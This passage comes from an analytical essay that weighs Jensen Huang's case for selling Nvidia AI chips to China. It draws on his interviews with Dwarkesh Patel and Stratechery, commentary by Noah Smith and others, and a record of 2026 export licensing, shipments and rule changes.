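3. A computing platform grows stronger with each developer who builds on it.
4. If American chips are absent from China, a Chinese AI stack will mature there and then spread abroad.

Huang therefore argues that American companies should compete in China. He would sell China good chips, but he told Patel that nobody wants to ship everything there, and that America should have the best chips, have the most of them and get them first.

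### Which half the argument needs

Premises 2 to 4 concern people who work in China. Chinese researchers in California already use American hardware and are advancing American AI.

At most about 41% of elite researchers work in China, so the argument must start from less than half. That weakens it only somewhat, because if a platform gains from each developer, losing 41% of them is about four-fifths as bad as losing 50%. A bigger weakness is that the platform claim is about developers rather than elite researchers, and nobody has a good count of developers in China.

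Huang still mixes the two meanings. He told Patel that "most of the AI researchers in all of these AI labs are Chinese", then said that China has 50% of the world's AI researchers. Moments later he said China had "most" of them. They had just been discussing a model from Anthropic, so he seems to have been counting employees of American companies among China's assets. Later in the interview he said that 50% of AI developers "are in China", which is the claim his platform argument depends on.

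The figure supports welcoming immigrant researchers better than it supports chip sales, because the case for immigration depends only on where researchers come from. Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025) quotes Huang in Washington that October saying that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that American labs employ a significant number of them. He added that the United States must remain a country where "immigrants like myself" want to study and build a career. If more than half of elite researchers start out in China, a country that turns them away loses access to much of the world's talent. Sheehan and Zhuang also found that those who settle in America tend to stay.

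The two arguments conflict slightly. Each Chinese researcher who stays in America is one fewer developer in China for Nvidia to win. Researchers also probably prefer to work where chips are plentiful, and if so, selling chips to China would help Chinese companies keep researchers at home.

### Nvidia's interest

Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, which he compared to all of Boeing. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, warns about this kind of financial motive at the start of *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, his commentary on the April interview. He calls Huang an unreliable narrator who is "doubtless talking his agenda and book". Senator Elizabeth Warren went further at the December 2026 hearing and accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify the sales, according to Hendrix.

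Huang's financial interest is a good reason to check claims that rest mainly on his word, such as how many AI chips China can make, but it doesn't affect whether his argument is sound. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery and doesn't sell chips, told Huang that he agreed with him. Thompson thinks America should win by innovating faster, and that trying to win by "pulling up the ladder" is un-American.

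Opponents of the sales have interests too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). His company competes with Chinese AI developers. Huang complained to Patel that America was giving up a market "all for the benefit of one company", apparently meaning Anthropic.

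### Would China advance anyway?

Huang thinks controls can't hold China back mainly because its researchers are so good. But Patel argued that researchers need compute, the processing power for training and running models, so China's having so many good researchers is "the thing that makes it so scary" to sell it more chips.

Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one raises the value of the other. As a rough model, suppose that a country's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its researchers and its compute. Cutting its compute to a tenth would then cut its output to about a third, and doubling its researchers would raise the value of each extra chip by about 40%. The effect is weaker if clever algorithms can easily replace compute. But if researchers and chips are complements at all, Huang's 50% figure implies larger drawbacks as well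 as larger benefits from selling chips to China, because the researchers who would strengthen Nvidia's platform would also get the most out of its chips.

Patel illustrated that downside with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced but was withholding from the public. It had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software, and because an American company had such a model first, others had time to fix them. Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power. Export controls prevent Chinese chipmakers from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so they are limited to an older manufacturing process known as 7-nanometre.

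Huang replied that China has plenty of energy, chips and engineers. AI computing is parallel, so a country with abundant electricity can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. When Patel said a leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei had a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, Huang answered that the Chinese "use twice as many". He said Huawei had just had a record year and shipped "millions" of chips. He also argued that hardware matters less than ideas, because transistors improve by about 25% a year while better algorithms can bring tenfold gains.

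The point about electricity is sound, but it applies to running chips, not making them. If China needs two or three chips to replace one H200, it needs a supply of those chips, and Patel doubted that China could make enough over the next few years. Huang also said that the United States has 100 times more compute than anywhere else. He was probably exaggerating for effect, but if he was right, China's shortage is ten times worse than Patel estimated.

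The point about algorithms is stronger, since DeepSeek has built excellent models with limited hardware. But Huang said that Chinese researchers develop such smart algorithms "because they're limited in compute". In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thinks this largely invalidates the claim that China already has enough compute. He also asks why AI companies pay so much for Nvidia's chips, and why China would want them, if a larger number of cheap older chips would do. Smith doesn't consider the case for export controls conclusive either, but he finds it more coherent than Huang's.

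Smith is a little hard on Huang here. When Patel raised a similar contradiction, Huang answered, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." Chinese chips could be good enough to train capable models and still be worse than Nvidia's. But then buying from Nvidia would make Chinese labs more productive, which Huang more or less accepted: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

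Huang had begun by saying that China already had all the compute it needed, but by then he was saying that the benefits of selling American chips justified any help they gave China. The second position is easier to defend, but it depends on weighing the harm against the benefits, and Huang didn't do that. When Patel asked directly whether he acknowledged the potential downside, he answered by describing the harm of losing the market.

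### Do developers stay with a platform?

Huang described the platform effect to Stratechery as a cycle in which a large installed base of machines attracts developers, their work makes the machines more useful, and the company sells more of them. This is a fair account of how CUDA helped Nvidia succeed. It is less clear that selling chips in China now would keep Chinese developers on CUDA later.

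Patel pointed out that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years without locking anyone in, and that Chinese brands now dominate both markets. "We are not a car," Huang replied. He said drivers can easily change brands, but computing platforms such as x86 and ARM are hard to replace. Most personal computers use x86 processors and most phones use ARM, and programs built for one need rebuilding or translating to run on the other. CUDA is more like x86 than like a car, so Huang's comparison is the better one. Even so, Apple moved its Macs from x86 to ARM, so a company with enough money and control over its software can switch.

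The leading AI companies are in a similar position to Apple. Patel noted that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Huang said this takes a lot of work, and that customers in the Middle East and the global south will want models that run well out of the box. Both could be right, about different users. A large laboratory can pay engineers to adapt its code, while a small company will use whatever works. The biggest Chinese buyers, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, are more like the large laboratory, so lock-in is probably weakest for the companies that could do the most with the chips.

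If lock-in is strong, though, Chinese developers should be slow to abandon CUDA, and America could restrict sales for a few years without losing them. Huang argues that the controls "forced all of their AI ecosystem to focus on their internal architectures". Developers who would have put off switching now have to do it, and afterwards the same lock-in will keep them with Huawei. This is plausible, but it also means that the length of the restrictions may matter more than whether China has 40% or 50% of the world's developers.

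### Would a Chinese stack spread?

Huang's argument that the Chinese market matters to the rest of the world depends on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. He told Patel that China contributes more of them than any other country and that they are currently built on Nvidia's technology. If Chinese companies start to design them for Huawei's chips, foreign users will have a reason to buy those chips too. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei first.

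Patel doubted that an open model would stay tied to one company's chips, since others can adapt it. Huawei would also have to compete abroad with much more advanced Nvidia chips. Huang replied that the manufacturing process is only a small part of performance. By his account, transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, two generations of Nvidia chips three years apart, while overall performance rose 50-fold because of better design and software. This suggests that an older process wouldn't necessarily stop Huawei from competing. But Nvidia achieved the 50-fold gain, which is at least as good a reason to expect Huawei to struggle abroad.

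A more basic objection is that Beijing wants its own chips whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell there. Huang called the assumption that Nvidia would lose the market anyway a "loser attitude", and said, "If we lose it, we lose it. But why do we concede it?" This makes sense for a company, because a few more years of sales are worth having, but it is less convincing as national strategy. If American sales only delay the Chinese stack, the United States benefits temporarily, and China gets extra compute in the years that Patel considers critical.

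Thompson's version of the argument partly avoids this problem. He told Huang in the Stratechery interview that limiting chip sales while letting China buy chipmaking equipment was "precisely backwards", partly because chips are harder to track. Smith reports very little debate about the equipment controls and calls them a stunning success. Selling chips but withholding the equipment to make them would give Chinese companies less reason to switch to domestic chips, and would limit how good those chips could get. This is probably the most coherent policy based on Huang's premises, but it works only if Beijing lets the American chips in.

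### Chip sales by December 2026

So far Beijing has let in few of the chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers if it paid the US government 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). By the end of May it had approved more than 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its American rival AMD. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries in the US records are marked "Approved, not shipped".

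Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July. The first chips arrived in August, after Beijing began granting its own import licences. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

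Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, about 2% of its $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. At that rate China would bring in a little under $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the market Huang had described. These sales have now stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who ran the company during Huang's brief absence in November, announced the halt without explaining it. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports, though several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

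Washington has meanwhile tightened the rules on chips outside China. In November BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, issued a rule against using American chips remotely to get around the restrictions. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires one for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

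The workarounds that led to this rule are evidence about whether controls slow China down. Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. In Hendrix's transcript, committee chairman Tim Scott cites reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Southeast Asia. Companies would hardly go to this trouble if domestic chips were as good and as plentiful, so compute seems to be scarce in China.

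Because of the same leaks, however, nobody has seen how Chinese AI would fare under controls that worked. Chinese models have kept improving quickly, but some of that progress probably depended on American chips. Huang is right that the controls, as enforced, haven't stopped China, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they make no difference. The controls also haven't fully separated Chinese developers from Nvidia's platform, since those who rent or smuggle its chips still use it.

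Huang's prediction that a Chinese stack would mature at home looks better. By August 2026 domestic chips had cornered the Chinese market, according to James. But by then Washington had been licensing H200 sales for months, and Beijing was keeping most of the chips out. Looser American policy didn't bring back the competition Huang wanted. He can reasonably say that the change came too late, because earlier restrictions had already pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. It is hard to know whether Beijing would have welcomed Nvidia if Washington had never imposed those restrictions.

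The spread of Chinese chips to other countries is still mostly a forecast, and Huang asked Patel to judge him on it in a few years. Much will depend on how easily Nvidia can sell in the countries where Huawei looks for customers. If those include Malaysia or Brazil, the November rule has made it harder for Nvidia to sell there.
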